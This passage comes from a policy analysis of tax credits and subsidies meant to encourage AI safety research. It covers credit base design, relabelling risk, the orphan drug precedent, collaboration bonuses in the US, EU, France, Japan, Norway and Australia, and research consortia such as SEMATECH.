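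### What the base does to the incentive

Suppose a developer's spending on safety research rises from $200 million to $260 million. A 25% credit on the increase alone costs the government $15 million, while a 25% credit on all the spending costs $65 million, of which $50 million subsidizes the $200 million the developer was already spending. Under either credit, each extra dollar of research seems to cost the developer 75 cents, so the credit on the increase alone looks like better value.

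Americans for Responsible Innovation did not say clearly which version it meant. The group's explainer, Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, applies the 25% to all $40 million of an imaginary company's qualifying research, which suggests that last year's spending is only a threshold to exceed. The same example treats the resulting $10 million as income exempt from tax, which would make it a deduction worth about 5% of the research cost instead of a credit worth 25%.

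A threshold of this kind can reward a trivial increase in spending. A developer that spent $200 million last year gets nothing if it spends $200 million again, but about $50 million if it spends one dollar more. The threshold also penalises uneven spending. A developer that goes from $200 million to $260 million and then $250 million collects $65 million in the first year and nothing in the second. If it had spent only $240 million in the first year, it would have collected $60 million and then $62.5 million, a total of $57.5 million more in credits for $20 million less spending on research.

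Paying only for the rise in spending avoids the windfall but removes most of the incentive, which is worse. This year's spending becomes next year's base, so an extra dollar of research earns 25 cents now and, if spending keeps growing, takes 25 cents off next year's credit. At 10% interest, that future loss is worth 25 ÷ 1.10 = 22.7 cents today, which leaves a real incentive of about 2 cents.

A developer that plans to cut its safety research next year avoids this loss, because it would not have earned a credit that year anyway. It keeps the whole 25 cents, so the credit is worth the most to a developer that does not plan to sustain the research.

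The table compares four designs for a developer whose spending goes from $200 million to $260 million and then to $300 million.

| What the 25% applies to | Credit at $260 million | Credit at $300 million | Real value of an extra dollar in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All spending | $65 million | $75 million | 25 cents |
| All spending, if it exceeds last year's | $65 million | $75 million | 25 cents |
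| The rise over last year | $15 million | $10 million | about 2 cents |
| Spending above a fixed $200 million | $15 million | $25 million | 25 cents |

### The same flaw in the early US research credit

Congress made a similar mistake in 1981. The original research credit paid 25% of a company's research spending above its average for the previous three years. An extra dollar of research therefore earned 25 cents but raised that average by a third of a dollar in each of the next three years, which reduced the company's later credits. At 10% interest, a growing company lost almost 21 of the 25 cents this way.

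Many companies also owed too little tax to use the credit immediately. Allowing for this, the economist Rosanne Altshuler estimated that the average credit on an additional dollar of research in 1981 was only 1.3%, or 2.3% if companies with larger research budgets count for more. Bronwyn Hall's *R&D Tax Policy During the 1980s* reports this estimate and a study of 592 firms that found no reliable evidence that the credit affected total research spending.

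GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated in *Tax Policy and Administration* (1989) that the credit led to between $1 billion and $2.5 billion of additional research from 1981 to 1985 and cost $7 billion in tax revenue. GAO later put this at 15 to 36 cents of research for each dollar of lost tax. The benefits to society could still have exceeded the cost, because research is often worth much more than a company spends on it. But GAO recommended replacing the moving average with a fixed base that would grow with the economy, and Congress dropped the moving average that same year.

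The result was poor because the base kept most of the price cut from reaching companies, but companies do respond to the price of research. *Do Tax Credits Stimulate R&D Spending* (Rao, 2016) used confidential tax returns from 1981 to 1991 and found that companies did more research relative to their sales when its after-tax cost fell.

Later versions have not solved the problem. The simplified credit still uses a moving base, though it counts only half of the three-year average. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the credit on additional research now averages 8.2%, far below the headline rates. It also finds that the design targets new research no better than a flat credit on all research would.

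Even a well-designed fixed base would suit AI companies poorly because they grow so fast. If a developer doubles its research budget and keeps the same share for safety, its safety spending might rise from $200 million to $400 million. A 25% credit on spending above $200 million would then pay the company $50 million even though its priorities had not changed. If the base were instead a share of the developer's total research spending, the credit would reward only a shift towards safety, though a developer that expanded safety and other research at the same rate would get nothing.

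The general credit was also unreliable for a long time. Congress extended it 16 times before making it permanent in 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Tax Credit*. A ten-year term would at least give a developer hiring for a safety project some confidence that the credit would outlast the project.

### Why the findings have to be published

An ordinary safety credit is not an incentive to collaborate. A developer could collect it, keep every result secret and leave its rivals to repeat the work. The publication condition changes this, because the public pays part of the cost and every developer can use the result. In the terms of the first section, the government is buying a spillover. (Some governments go further and pay more for joint projects.)

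A developer will accept this bargain only if the credit is worth more to it than secrecy. If its findings would give it a $100 million advantage over rivals, it will not publish them for a $65 million credit. But it can claim the credit only for the projects it does not mind revealing. Developers will therefore claim it for the findings they lose least by sharing, including many they would have published anyway.

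A published paper may also be of limited use to a competitor. To repeat a safety test, engineers need the code, the test material and some account of what went wrong. Haykel would let the agencies that run the credit set the standard for publication. That standard could matter more than the credit's rate, because a weak one could let a developer qualify with a short summary that no rival can use.

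Sharing safety findings does not end a race, though in Fudenberg and Koh's model faster progress on safety makes racing less attractive.

Some results cannot safely be published. A safety team may discover a reliable way around a model's safeguards, or write test questions that would help somebody make a biological weapon. Publishing test questions can also ruin the test, because later models may learn the answers in training. A developer could still report that it ran such a test, how the model did and what changes the developer made as a result. It could share the dangerous details with other developers in confidence.

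Developers will also want, for commercial reasons, to withhold details such as how they built the model, and may claim they are doing so for security. Neither the proposal nor the explainer says who would settle disputes over these claims. If developers can redact whatever they like, the government may pay for research that stays secret.

### Relabelling

The main objection to a safety credit is that a developer could relabel ordinary research as safety research without changing what it does. This is unusually easy in AI. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers can stop it from giving dangerous advice, but it also makes it more pleasant to use and easier to sell. The law may already require some work on privacy. Much of what a product team does could pass as research on human-AI collaboration.

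The best measurement of relabelling comes from China. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied InnoCom, a programme that lowers a company's income tax rate if its research spending reaches a set share of its sales. After a reform in 2008, the threshold was 6% for small firms, 4% for medium ones and 3% for large ones. A qualifying firm paid 15% tax on its profits instead of 25%.

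The reward for crossing the threshold could be very large. For example, a medium-sized firm with sales of 100 million yuan and profits of 10 million would save about a million yuan in tax by raising its research spending by 100,000 yuan, from 3.9 million to 4 million.

Many firms reported research spending at or just above the threshold. The programme raised reported research spending by 25% among large firms in 2011, 17% among medium ones and 10% among small ones. But Chinese accounts list research under administrative expenses, and other administrative expenses dropped sharply at the same threshold. Some firms had evidently reported office costs as research. Using a model fitted to these patterns, Chen and colleagues estimate that 24.2% of reported research spending was relabelled.

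Relabelling a quarter of reported spending would be a serious problem for a safety credit. If 24.2% of the $260 million in the earlier example were relabelled, that would be $63 million, more than the entire $60 million rise from $200 million. A developer could appear to have increased its safety research by 30% without doing anything new.

The Chinese figure comes from manufacturing firms under a lower tax rate with a sharp threshold, not from a credit, so it is not a forecast for AI. Relabelling one kind of AI research as another could be harder to detect than relabelling office costs, since the same people may do both kinds on the same computers. But there are only a few frontier developers, so auditors could examine each one closely. Chen and colleagues find that when relabelling is easy, a threshold can work better than an ordinary credit because fewer firms qualify and the government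 can concentrate its checks on them.

Checking claims is also a burden. In 2009 GAO described disputes over the general research credit and the documents needed to support a claim, and warned that companies have less reason to do the research if they are unsure of getting the credit. *Research Credit Audits* (Roberson, Donatello and colleagues, 2026) reports that the IRS has scrutinised claims more intensely in recent years. The IRS therefore has experience with research audits, but it would need outside experts to judge whether an experiment was really about safety.

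Arbel takes the objection seriously and says the law review article includes audits to address it. Arbel's main reply, though, is that developers already have enough incentive to invest in capabilities. They would gain little from an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy, and could damage their reputations if they were caught.

A developer could claim the credit without changing how it spends its money, by relabeling some of its existing work as safety research. The more it already spends on capabilities, the more work it has to relabel. If $1 billion of ordinary research passed as safety research, a 25% credit would be worth $250 million. Concern for its reputation may keep a developer from committing outright fraud, but is much less likely to keep it from interpreting a vague category generously.

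### Publishing everything instead of judging it

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, suggests a way to avoid most arguments about what counts as safety research. The US government would require each developer to set aside a minimum share of its compute for safety and publish the code and results of everything it runs on that compute. Auditors would mainly check that the work had been published, not whether it was safety research. A developer that used this compute for capability research would pay for it alone, while all its competitors would benefit.

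Lifland and colleagues note that under complete openness, safety researchers might avoid testing a company's newest code and algorithms to keep them from leaking. Their findings would then be less relevant to the systems that matter most. The proposal therefore exempts some material, such as code that would reveal a model's design. Researchers could ask outside auditors for further redactions, but the auditors would see everything and make sure that any progress on capabilities was published. The minimum would start at around 5% of compute, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and rise to perhaps 25% once the rules worked.

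This is a mandate with no tax credit attached, but the same rule could improve a credit. A developer that relabelled a $10 million capability project as safety research would receive a credit of $2.5 million. If it had to publish everything from the project, relabelling would be profitable only if secrecy was worth less than $2.5 million to it. Developers would therefore mostly keep valuable capability research out of the scheme.

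The rule would do less to prevent padding. A developer could keep rerunning old tests, publish the output and claim a quarter of the cost. The public would then pay for part of the padding, whereas under a mandate the developer would waste only its own compute. Somebody would therefore still have to judge whether the work was worth doing.

### The orphan drug credit

Arbel's chief precedent is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for half the cost of clinical trials on rare diseases. These companies had plenty of money but little commercial reason to spend it on rare diseases, just as AI developers have plenty of money but little commercial reason to spend it on safety. Arbel argues that the credit redirected the companies' next dollar of research, and points to the hundreds of orphan drugs approved since. OpenAI, by comparison, promised its safety team 20%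 of the compute it had secured but, by Arbel's account, gave the team only 1% to 2%.

The number of approvals does not show how many drugs the credit produced, because some would have appeared anyway and the Act also gave companies seven years of exclusive sales. *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization* (Yin, 2006) addressed the first problem by comparing rare diseases with diseases slightly too common to qualify. On average, the Act raised the number of trials begun each year for long-recognised rare diseases by 68%. For the rarest diseases, the increase lasted only a few years, probably because companies were returning to drugs they had already partly developed.

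The law's definition of a rare disease affected how companies used the credit. At first, a company had to show that a drug would be unprofitable, which was difficult, and few companies responded. In 1984 Congress switched to a simpler test, which counted a disease as rare if it had fewer than 200,000 American patients. Companies then began to divide common diseases into subgroups small enough to qualify. In the 2006 draft, Yin attributed about a quarter of the trials that the Act had generated to this artificial splitting.

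The published version, Yin's *R&D policy, agency costs and innovation in personalized medicine* (2009), is more favourable. It finds that subgroups of common diseases accounted for half of the total response to the Act, but that only 10% of this subgroup research, or about 5% of the total response, would have happened without it. Dividing diseases into subgroups sometimes produced drugs better suited to particular patients, although these were not the patients Congress intended to help.

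Other evidence is weaker. *The Economics of Pharmaceutical Development* (Matheny, 2013) found no significant jump in prescriptions at the 200,000-patient line. Companies could also claim the credit for parts of diseases just above the line, which may have made any jump smaller. A more direct test of the credit came in 2017, when Congress cut it from 50% to 25%, the rate now proposed for AI safety. *The Association Between the Orphan Drug Tax Credit Reduction and the Orphan Drug Pipeline* (Yang, 2022) found fewer new drug candidates after the cut, but the difference was not statistically significant and the sample was small.

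The comparison with AI has two further limits. An auditor can recognise a clinical trial because it is a distinct, regulated activity, but a safety experiment may look just like other AI research. The Act also rewarded companies with exclusive rights to sell their drugs, so it is a precedent for redirecting research but not for sharing it.

Yin (2008), in *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation*, suggests that the response was weak in the rarest diseases because a tax credit lowers the cost of research but doesn't raise the revenue from it. Much safety research also brings in little revenue, especially if the developer has to give the results away. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's credit for buyers could supply some of the missing revenue, but only if certifiers can tell which systems are safe.

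## Extra tax relief and aid for research done jointly

An ordinary research tax credit pays a company the same whether it works alone or with others. Several governments offer more for joint work, through tax relief or grants. They mostly designed these bonuses to get companies to work with universities and small firms, so two large AI developers working together on safety would often get nothing extra.

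### The American rules for research consortia

Section 41 of the U.S. Code (2018) favours joint research in two ways. The more generous is a credit for payments to an energy research consortium, which takes 20% of the payment off a company's tax bill. The credit applies from the first dollar, without a base amount that spending must exceed. To qualify, the consortium must mainly do energy research, as a charity or otherwise in the public interest. At least five unrelated funders must pay into it during the year, and none may provide more than half of the money.

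Companies under common control count as a single funder, so one corporate group cannot count as five. A payment that earns this credit cannot also earn another research credit. The definition sets no minimum contribution, so two companies could pay $49.85 million each, three others could pay $100,000 each, and together they would meet both numerical tests.

Outside energy, the benefit is much smaller. When a company pays somebody else to do research, usually only 65% of the price counts towards the general research credit. The share rises to 75% if the company pays a qualified research consortium (a tax-exempt body that mainly does scientific research) to work on behalf of at least two unrelated taxpayers. On a payment of $50 million, this adds $5 million to qualifying costs, worth at most $1 million at the 20% rate. The wages of a company's own researchers count in full, though its overheads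 do not.

A print of the U.S. Code authenticated in February 2026 still contained both rules. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 6765* (2025) also list a third rate, which counts the full price of energy research done for the company by a university, small business or federal laboratory. So even in energy, hiring a university can count for more than hiring a consortium of competitors.

### The European bonus for collaboration

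EU governments normally have to notify the European Commission before giving a company state aid, which includes grants and selective tax relief. The General Block Exemption Regulation waives this step for certain kinds of aid, within limits, and its article 25 covers research projects. Norway applies the same rules, and the Research Council of Norway reproduces the article's text.

A government may pay up to 50% of a company's costs for industrial research, meaning planned research towards new or much better products. The limit is 25% for experimental development, which is closer to the market. "Effective collaboration" raises either limit by 15 percentage points. A government can pay less than the limit or offer no bonus for collaboration.

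Companies that work together qualify if at least one of them is small or medium-sized, or if the project takes place in at least two countries of the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). None of them may bear more than 70% of the costs. A company can also qualify by working with a university or similar body that bears at least 10% of the costs and has the right to publish its own results. Two large AI developers with laboratories in the same country would need to bring in a smaller company or a university to qualify.

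The definition of collaboration is the main protection against sham partnerships. The partners must be independent of each other, define the project together, contribute to it and share its risks and results. Paying a laboratory to carry out a study does not count. This test is better than counting funders because a partner that only lends its name would fail it. To apply it, however, officials have to look at how the project works in practice.

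A company can get the same 15 points without a partner by publishing its results widely, for example as open-source software, or by committing to license them at a market price to any interested party in the European Economic Area. This may be the most useful part of the rule for AI safety, because a developer can earn the bonus even if it doubts that its rivals will cooperate.

Projects that at least three countries design together can get a larger bonus of 25 points. To get it, large companies must collaborate across at least three countries and publish or license the results. Companies cannot combine this bonus with the 15-point bonus.

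The current regulation expires at the end of December 2026. The European Commission planned to adopt its replacement by then and bring it into force on January 1, 2027. In a position paper from late October, *Universities call for smarter State aid rules to strengthen Europe’s innovation capacity* (2026), The Guild still treats the new text as a draft and asks for more support for university spin-offs.

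### One project, alone and with a rival

Suppose two large developers, one working in France and the other in Germany, both want a better method for detecting deception in AI systems. The research would cost $100 million and counts as industrial research. Both governments pay the maximum, and the developers split the costs of any joint project equally. (Aid this large might need the Commission's individual approval, which the example ignores.)

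| How they do the research | Total cost | Public aid | Cost left to each developer that takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer alone, results kept secret | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| One developer alone, results published | $100 million | $65 million | $35 million |
| Both separately, results kept secret | $200 million | $100 million | $50 million |
| Jointly, if there were no bonus | $100 million | $50 million | $25 million |
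| Jointly, with the 15-point bonus | $100 million | $65 million | $17.5 million |

Each developer saves $32.5 million by working jointly instead of alone and in secret. Of this, $25 million comes from sharing the cost and only $7.5 million from the bonus.

The bonus therefore changes few decisions. It makes a difference only if a developer puts the drawbacks of cooperating, such as legal costs, delays and what the rival might learn, at between $25 million and $32.5 million. If the figure is lower, the developer would cooperate without the bonus, and the government would be paying for a partnership that would have formed anyway. If it is higher, the developer will refuse even with the bonus.

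The public can still gain from the joint project. If both developers would otherwise have done the same research separately with aid, the government pays $65 million instead of $100 million. But if only one of them would have done it, the bonus costs the government an extra $15 million.

The American energy credit would not cover this project, because it is not energy research and has only two funders. A version for AI safety that accepted two funders would give each developer $10 million on its $50 million payment, before an adjustment that most companies make to avoid a double benefit. The general credit would usually give a fast-growing developer half as much for the same amount of its own research, because the credit's base can never be less than half of current research spending. An extra dollar of research may therefore earn only 10 cents.

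### France, Japan, Norway and Australia

France used to count payments to public laboratories at twice their value in its general research credit. In 2022 it replaced this with a separate credit for collaborative research, initially for contracts signed by the end of 2025. A company could claim 40% of what a research organisation charged it, or 50% if the company was small or medium-sized. The organisation had to be independent of the company, bear at least 10% of the project's costs and keep the right to publish its own results. It also had to charge for the work at cost, which made it harder to inflate the bill. The credit covered no more than €6 million of spending a year, so a large company could receive at most €2.4 million. That is very little money for a frontier developer, which also could not claim the credit for work with a rival.

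Japan's open-innovation credit is more useful to competitors. In the early 2020s, a company could claim 30% of its costs for joint research with universities and public research institutes, 25% with certain research start-ups and 20% with other companies. The law excludes affiliated companies, and partners have to confirm the costs. Two large rivals could therefore qualify, though at the lowest rate. The credit could not exceed 10% of the company's corporate tax, so a company that owed no tax received nothing.

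Norway's SkatteFUNN tax credit once gave companies a higher spending limit if they bought research from approved institutions. Since 2020, a single limit of 25 million kroner a year has covered both a company's own research and the research it buys, so the credit no longer does much to reward working together. At a rate of 19%, it is worth up to 4.75 million kroner a year, or about half a million dollars. Companies that owe less tax than the credit receive the difference in cash, which is one way to support companies without profits.

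In Australia, a 2016 review of the research tax incentive by Bill Ferris, Alan Finkel and John Fraser proposed a collaboration premium of up to 20%. It would have applied to work with publicly funded research organisations and to the cost of employing recent doctoral graduates in science and technology. The government did not adopt it, and its 2018 reform plan instead offered more to companies that spent a larger share of their budgets on research. Parliament passed a revised version in 2020, which does not require companies to have a partner to earn the higher rate.

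| Scheme | Partner that earns the extra support | Could two large rivals claim it by themselves? |
|---|---|---|
| US energy consortium credit | A consortium with at least five unrelated funders | No |
| US 75% rule | A research body working for at least two unrelated taxpayers | Yes, if they pay such a body |
| EU collaboration bonus | A smaller company, a company in a cross-border project, or a research organisation | Only if the project crosses a border |
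| French collaborative credit | A research organisation | No |
| Japanese open-innovation credit | A university, start-up or other company | Yes, at the lowest rate |
| SkatteFUNN before 2020 | An approved research institution | No |
| Australian proposal | A publicly funded research organisation | No |

Governments have good reason to prefer universities as research partners for companies. A university does not sell a competing product, so a company risks less by working with it. The public also risks less, because companies that do research together may find it easier to agree on prices. But studying safety with a university may not change a developer's relationship with other developers, and its rivals benefit only if the university publishes something they can use.

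### Whether the bonuses create partnerships

Companies have made little use of the American credits. The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2017 the credits for energy consortia and university basic research together covered $426 million of spending, or 0.1% of all research that qualified under section 41. It concludes that the credits probably have little influence on American research. The energy consortium credit is generous by American standards, at 20% with no base amount, so its low use suggests that finding partners and setting up a consortium is a bigger obstacle than the cost of the research. The credit also covers only energy research, which keeps the total down.

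Public support for research in general may encourage some partnerships more than others. In a 2008 study of Spanish manufacturers, Isabel Busom and Andrea Fernández-Ribas found that firms in public research programmes were more likely to cooperate with public research organisations. The effect on partnerships between companies was smaller, and appeared only among firms that already had valuable knowledge. Frontier developers have such knowledge, but they also have more to lose by sharing it than most manufacturers do.

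Some evidence suggests that joint projects do better. In a 2007 study, Dirk Czarnitzki, Bernd Ebersberger and Andreas Fier matched similar firms in Germany and Finland and found that collaboration generally went with more research and patenting. In Germany, subsidies for firms that worked alone had no significant effect on either. Ådne Cappelen, Arvid Raknerud and Marina Rybalka reported in 2012 that Norwegian firms that worked with other firms were more likely to innovate successfully. They also found that SkatteFUNN helped firms develop new production processes but did not appear to lead to more patents or to products new to the market.

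These results support joint research more than they support a bonus for it. Successful firms may find partners more easily, and matching can only account for differences that researchers can observe. None of the three studies compares otherwise identical projects with and without an extra 15 or 20%, a comparison a government would need before setting a rate. Patents are also a poor measure of safety research, where a useful result may be a test that anybody can run.

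Evidence on European aid schemes could become scarcer because, according to Lexxion's *The Draft New GBER*, the draft EU regulation would no longer require governments to evaluate schemes that cost more than €150 million a year. The regulation would also presume that tax relief changes companies' behaviour if they receive it automatically under objective criteria. Companies received the American research credit of the 1980s in this way, but GAO estimated that it added far less research spending than it cost in lost tax.

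### Drafting a bonus for AI developers

Legislatures could adapt these rules for AI, but copying them unchanged would mostly pay developers to work with universities. To reward cooperation between rivals, the law would have to require at least two unrelated frontier developers in each project. Universities and small firms could still join.

Deciding which developers count as unrelated is hard. American tax law generally treats companies as related when they have more than half of their ownership in common. Google is a large investor in Anthropic but owns far less than half of it, so the two would count as unrelated even though Google profits when Anthropic does well. A lower threshold, such as 10%, would stop an investor from collecting a bonus for helping a company it partly owns, but it would also exclude some real collaborations between competitors.

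The law would also have to settle who owns the results. If only the partners can use them, two leading developers could use public money to pull further ahead of a third. The European option of licensing at a market price is fairer, but a smaller developer may be unable to afford a valuable safety method. Free licences for safety uses would spread the method furthest, with exceptions for findings that are dangerous to release. Developers would accept this more readily if the licence covered only what the project produced and each partner kept control of the models and code it brought.

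A cap on any one company's share of the cost should leave room for unequal partners. Under the American limit of 50%, two developers would have to pay exactly the same amount. The European limit of 70% would let one pay $70 million and the other $30 million. A minimum share of perhaps 10% for each developer counted towards the test would keep out token partners.

Partners can easily manipulate their shares of the cost when they contribute compute instead of cash. A developer could value its spare computing time at the full retail price and appear to have paid half. The law could count only the actual cost, as the European rules do when they limit equipment costs to depreciation during the project. American rules are less suitable because they exclude the cost of a company's own equipment. According to the IRS, rented computers qualify only if they are off the company's premises and the company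 is not their operator or primary user. A developer that rents a whole data centre for its own use might fail that test, and the credit would then not cover one of its largest research costs.

The American credit is worth less to developers without taxable profits because it is not refundable. Companies can carry it forward for 20 years, but the Congressional Research Service cites a Treasury estimate that they cannot use about half of their credits in the year they claim them. Certain small companies with annual receipts below $5 million can instead use up to $500,000 of the credit against payroll tax. If a profitable developer and a loss-making one each earn a $10 million credit from a joint project, the profitable one gets its money at once. If the other has to wait five years, its credit is worth only $6.2 million today at 10% interest. A refundable credit, like Norway's, would treat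 them equally.

Companies that owe no tax can still receive European grants, but the rules generally exclude an "undertaking in difficulty", which includes most limited companies that have lost more than half of the capital their shareholders put in. A developer that had raised $10 billion and lost $6 billion could be excluded even if investors wanted to give it more. Lexxion notes that the draft regulation would let certain start-ups receive research aid despite such losses. A large developer might not count as a start-up, so an AI scheme would need its own test of whether a company can finish the project.

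## What subsidised research consortia have achieved in other industries

A bonus for joint research is a good use of public money only if rivals achieve more together than apart. They may achieve less, because partners who set their research budgets together can agree to keep them small. Economists have worked out when to expect each result, and the United States and Japan have funded enough research consortia to test some of this theory.

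### When partners do more research

In the standard model, from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988), two firms sell the same product. They first choose how much research to do and then compete for customers. The letters below are defined separately from those in the earlier games.

- The price is *P* = *a* − *bQ*, where *Q* is the two firms' total output, so the price falls as they produce more.
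- Before any research, each unit costs *A* to make. A firm's own research, *x*, lowers its unit cost by *x*, and its rival's research lowers it by β times the amount the rival does. The spillover rate β is 0 if firms keep their results entirely secret and 1 if a rival benefits as much as the firm that did the work.
- Research costs γ*x*²/2, so twice as much research costs four times as much.

One firm's research helps its rival by lowering the rival's costs for free, but it also lowers the first firm's own costs, which makes it a stronger competitor. Overall, the rival's output changes in proportion to 2β − 1, so the research harms the rival when β is below one half and helps it when β is above one half.

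A firm that decides alone ignores its effect on the rival. It does this much research:

*x* = (*a* − *A*)(2 − β) / [4.5*b*γ − (2 − β)(1 + β)].

If the firms set their research budgets together to maximize their joint profits, but still compete for customers, each does

*x* = (*a* − *A*)(1 + β) / [4.5*b*γ − (1 + β)²].

The two amounts are equal when β is one half. Cooperation increases research when β is higher and reduces it when β is lower. The table shows an example in which *a* is 200, *A* is 100, *b* is 1 and γ is 2.

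| Spillover rate β | How the firms set research | Research by each firm | Fall in unit cost | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Separately | 26 | 32 | 112 |
| 0.2 | Jointly | 16 | 19 | 121 |
| 0.8 | Separately | 18 | 32 | 112 |
| 0.8 | Jointly | 31 | 56 | 96 |

When β is 0.2, much of the reward for research comes from taking customers from the rival, so partners that set their budgets jointly agree to do less research, and customers pay more. When β is 0.8, firms that set their budgets separately hold back on research because the rival would get most of the benefit for free. Joint budgets remove that reason to hold back, so research rises and the price falls.

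The firms' profits rise by about 7% in both cases, so rivals' willingness to work together is no evidence that the public will gain. It also means they may not need a subsidy, as d'Aspremont and Jacquemin point out. The public's gain depends on the partners continuing to compete for customers. If they also set output together when β is 0.8, they do even more research (38 each), but the price is 116, higher than with no cooperation.

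### What the model suggests about AI

Safety findings often spread easily, but developers guard their capability research much more closely because it gives them their lead. If spillovers (β) are high for safety and low for capability, pooling both kinds of research should increase safety research and reduce capability research, and both changes would be welcome in a dangerous race.

This is an inference from a model of factory costs, and it rests on several assumptions, including that spillovers differ in this way. In a published correction, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) note that general, early-stage research tends to spread more than applied development. By that reasoning, a general method for testing models would tend to spread more than a safeguard built for one company's product. Some capability research also spreads, because engineers change employers and rivals study each other's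 products.

Safety research also has to be profitable for developers to cooperate on it. In the model, every unit of research cuts costs, so firms want some of it even when they decide alone. A safeguard that protects only outsiders would earn neither developer anything, so they would not research it even if they decided together. Cooperation can stop developers from waiting for each other to pay, but making them account for harm to the public requires liability or a subsidy.

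Finally, capability research falls only if the developers set their capability budgets together. A consortium confined to safety would leave those budgets unchanged or could raise them. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models firms that run both joint and private projects, and finds that sharing information within the joint project also increases private research. A developer that learns from its partners how to control an AI model more reliably may find it more profitable to build a stronger one. An agreement to cut capability research would avoid this, but competition authorities would have good reason to examine it, since such cuts harm customers in the model. The model also has no prize for finishing first, which was the main reason to hurry in the race models.

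### Sharing results without sharing budgets

Many proposals for AI would require developers to share findings but let each decide how much to spend. Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992), in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, found that this arrangement can lead to less technological improvement and higher prices than if firms worked separately. Of the arrangements they compared, firms did best when they shared results and also set budgets together.

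The formulas above show why. Full sharing raises β to 1. If each firm still chooses its own amount of research, it does only 14 units, because it can use everything the other finds. Unit costs then fall by 29, compared with 32 when the firms worked separately, and the price rises to 114. If the firms also set their research budgets together, each does 40 units and the price falls to 80.

A rule that developers must publish their safety findings could therefore reduce safety research unless it came with a commitment to spend. A tax credit weakens this effect by making research cheaper. The AI Futures Project's proposal would counter it directly by requiring each developer to reserve a minimum share of its compute for safety and publish the results.

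*Competing Research Joint Ventures* (Kamien and Zang, 1993) shows that splitting an industry-wide research consortium into exactly two competing ones sometimes leads to lower prices. Splitting an AI safety consortium would be worthwhile only if the gain from competition outweighed the cost of running some tests twice and the risk of two incompatible standards.

### SEMATECH

SEMATECH, short for semiconductor manufacturing technology, is the best-known American research consortium. The government and 14 American companies, including Intel, IBM, AT&T, Motorola and Texas Instruments, set it up in 1987. They were responding to Japanese chip makers, which had rapidly gained market share in the early 1980s, and the Defense Department worried about depending on foreign suppliers. A 1984 law had already reduced the antitrust risk of joint research.

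*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) describes how Sematech, the US semiconductor consortium, was funded and staffed. The Defense Department matched members' contributions with up to $100 million a year, just under half of a budget of about $200 million. Each member paid 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Members also lent about 220 of the 400 technical employees at the Texas laboratory, for periods of six to 30 months. Several executives told GAO that technology spread most easily through personal contact.

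SEMATECH's members cooperated on manufacturing methods while competing on products, because the consortium did not design or sell chips and did not limit members' own research. AI developers might similarly cooperate on safety tests while competing on models.

The minimum and maximum dues favoured large companies. A company with $50 million in sales paid 2% of that, while one with $3 billion paid 0.5%. Smaller firms such as Cypress Semiconductor complained that they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year. An AI safety consortium with similar dues could end up with an agenda that suits the largest developers, because they would be the ones who joined.

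SEMATECH at first gave its members privileges over outsiders. Equipment makers that developed a product with its help could not sell it to non-members for a year, and members had exclusive use of the consortium's knowledge for two years. These rules gave companies a reason to join and pay, but SEMATECH dropped them after outsiders and equipment makers objected strongly. Exclusivity would be harder to defend in AI safety, since an accident at a developer outside the consortium could hurt just as many people. But without it, developers have more reason to stay out and use the results for free, which strengthens the case for public money or compulsory membership.

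### How the research agenda changed

SEMATECH originally planned to develop advanced manufacturing processes and pass them to its members. One early priority was to narrow the circuit lines on a chip from 0.80 to 0.25 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). Around 1990, SEMATECH moved towards paying equipment makers to build better machines. Its spending on these projects rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million of a $233 million budget in 1991.

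Three members, LSI Logic, Micron and Harris, left over the next two years, all complaining that the consortium had strayed from its original purpose and was giving cash to equipment companies. Those that stayed probably found the new agenda easier to accept, because they could all buy better machines without revealing how they made their own chips.

AI developers could similarly jointly fund things they all buy or use, such as testing software, secure computing equipment or training for outside evaluators. This would require less trust than joint work on their own models, but they would learn less about dangers that can be found only by studying those models.

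### What lower research spending means

Irwin and Klenow tested two hypotheses about how SEMATECH affected its members' research spending. Their total spending should have risen, by up to 1% of sales, if the consortium committed them to research that each would otherwise have left to others. It should have fallen if the consortium let them share work that each would otherwise have done alone. Irwin and Klenow compared members with other American semiconductor firms from 1970 to 1993, allowing for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected the whole industry.

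"High-Tech R&D Subsidies: Estimating the Effects of Sematech" (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) estimated that membership in Sematech, the subsidised US semiconductor consortium, reduced firms' research spending by about 1.4% of sales. In 1991 this was a cut of about $300 million, or 9% of total research spending by the firms in the sample. The paper concluded that the consortium had mainly let its members share work, and that firms have good reason to do that without a subsidy.

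A consortium can reduce its members' research spending without reducing what they learn. If 14 companies would each have spent $10 million testing the same machine, testing it once together saves $130 million, and all of them learn just as much. A government that judged an AI safety consortium by its members' safety budgets could mistake this saving for a failure. But it would also need to know how developers used the savings, because they could spend them on capability research.

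The estimate is fragile. The sample covered only firms whose main business was semiconductors, which left out IBM, AT&T and six other founding members. Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, obtained some of the original data and found serious errors in the published results, including two sets of estimates printed under each other's headings. When they reran the analysis, membership reduced research spending by 1.5% of sales with firms weighted by assets, but had almost exactly zero effect with firms weighted equally. When they added 46 firms and five more years of data, the estimates became even less stable, though they tended to show lower spending.

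Flamm and Wang also argue that sharing research can justify a subsidy. Joint research can make private research worthwhile. In an invented example, a developer must spend $60 million on tests before it can build a $20 million safeguard worth $70 million to it. Alone, it would lose $10 million, so it does neither. If two developers split the cost of the tests, each spends $50 million in total and makes a net gain of $20 million. Both go ahead, and total research spending rises from nothing to $100 million. A subsidy can also be justified when research is worth more to society than to the firms that pay for it, as is very likely with AI safety.

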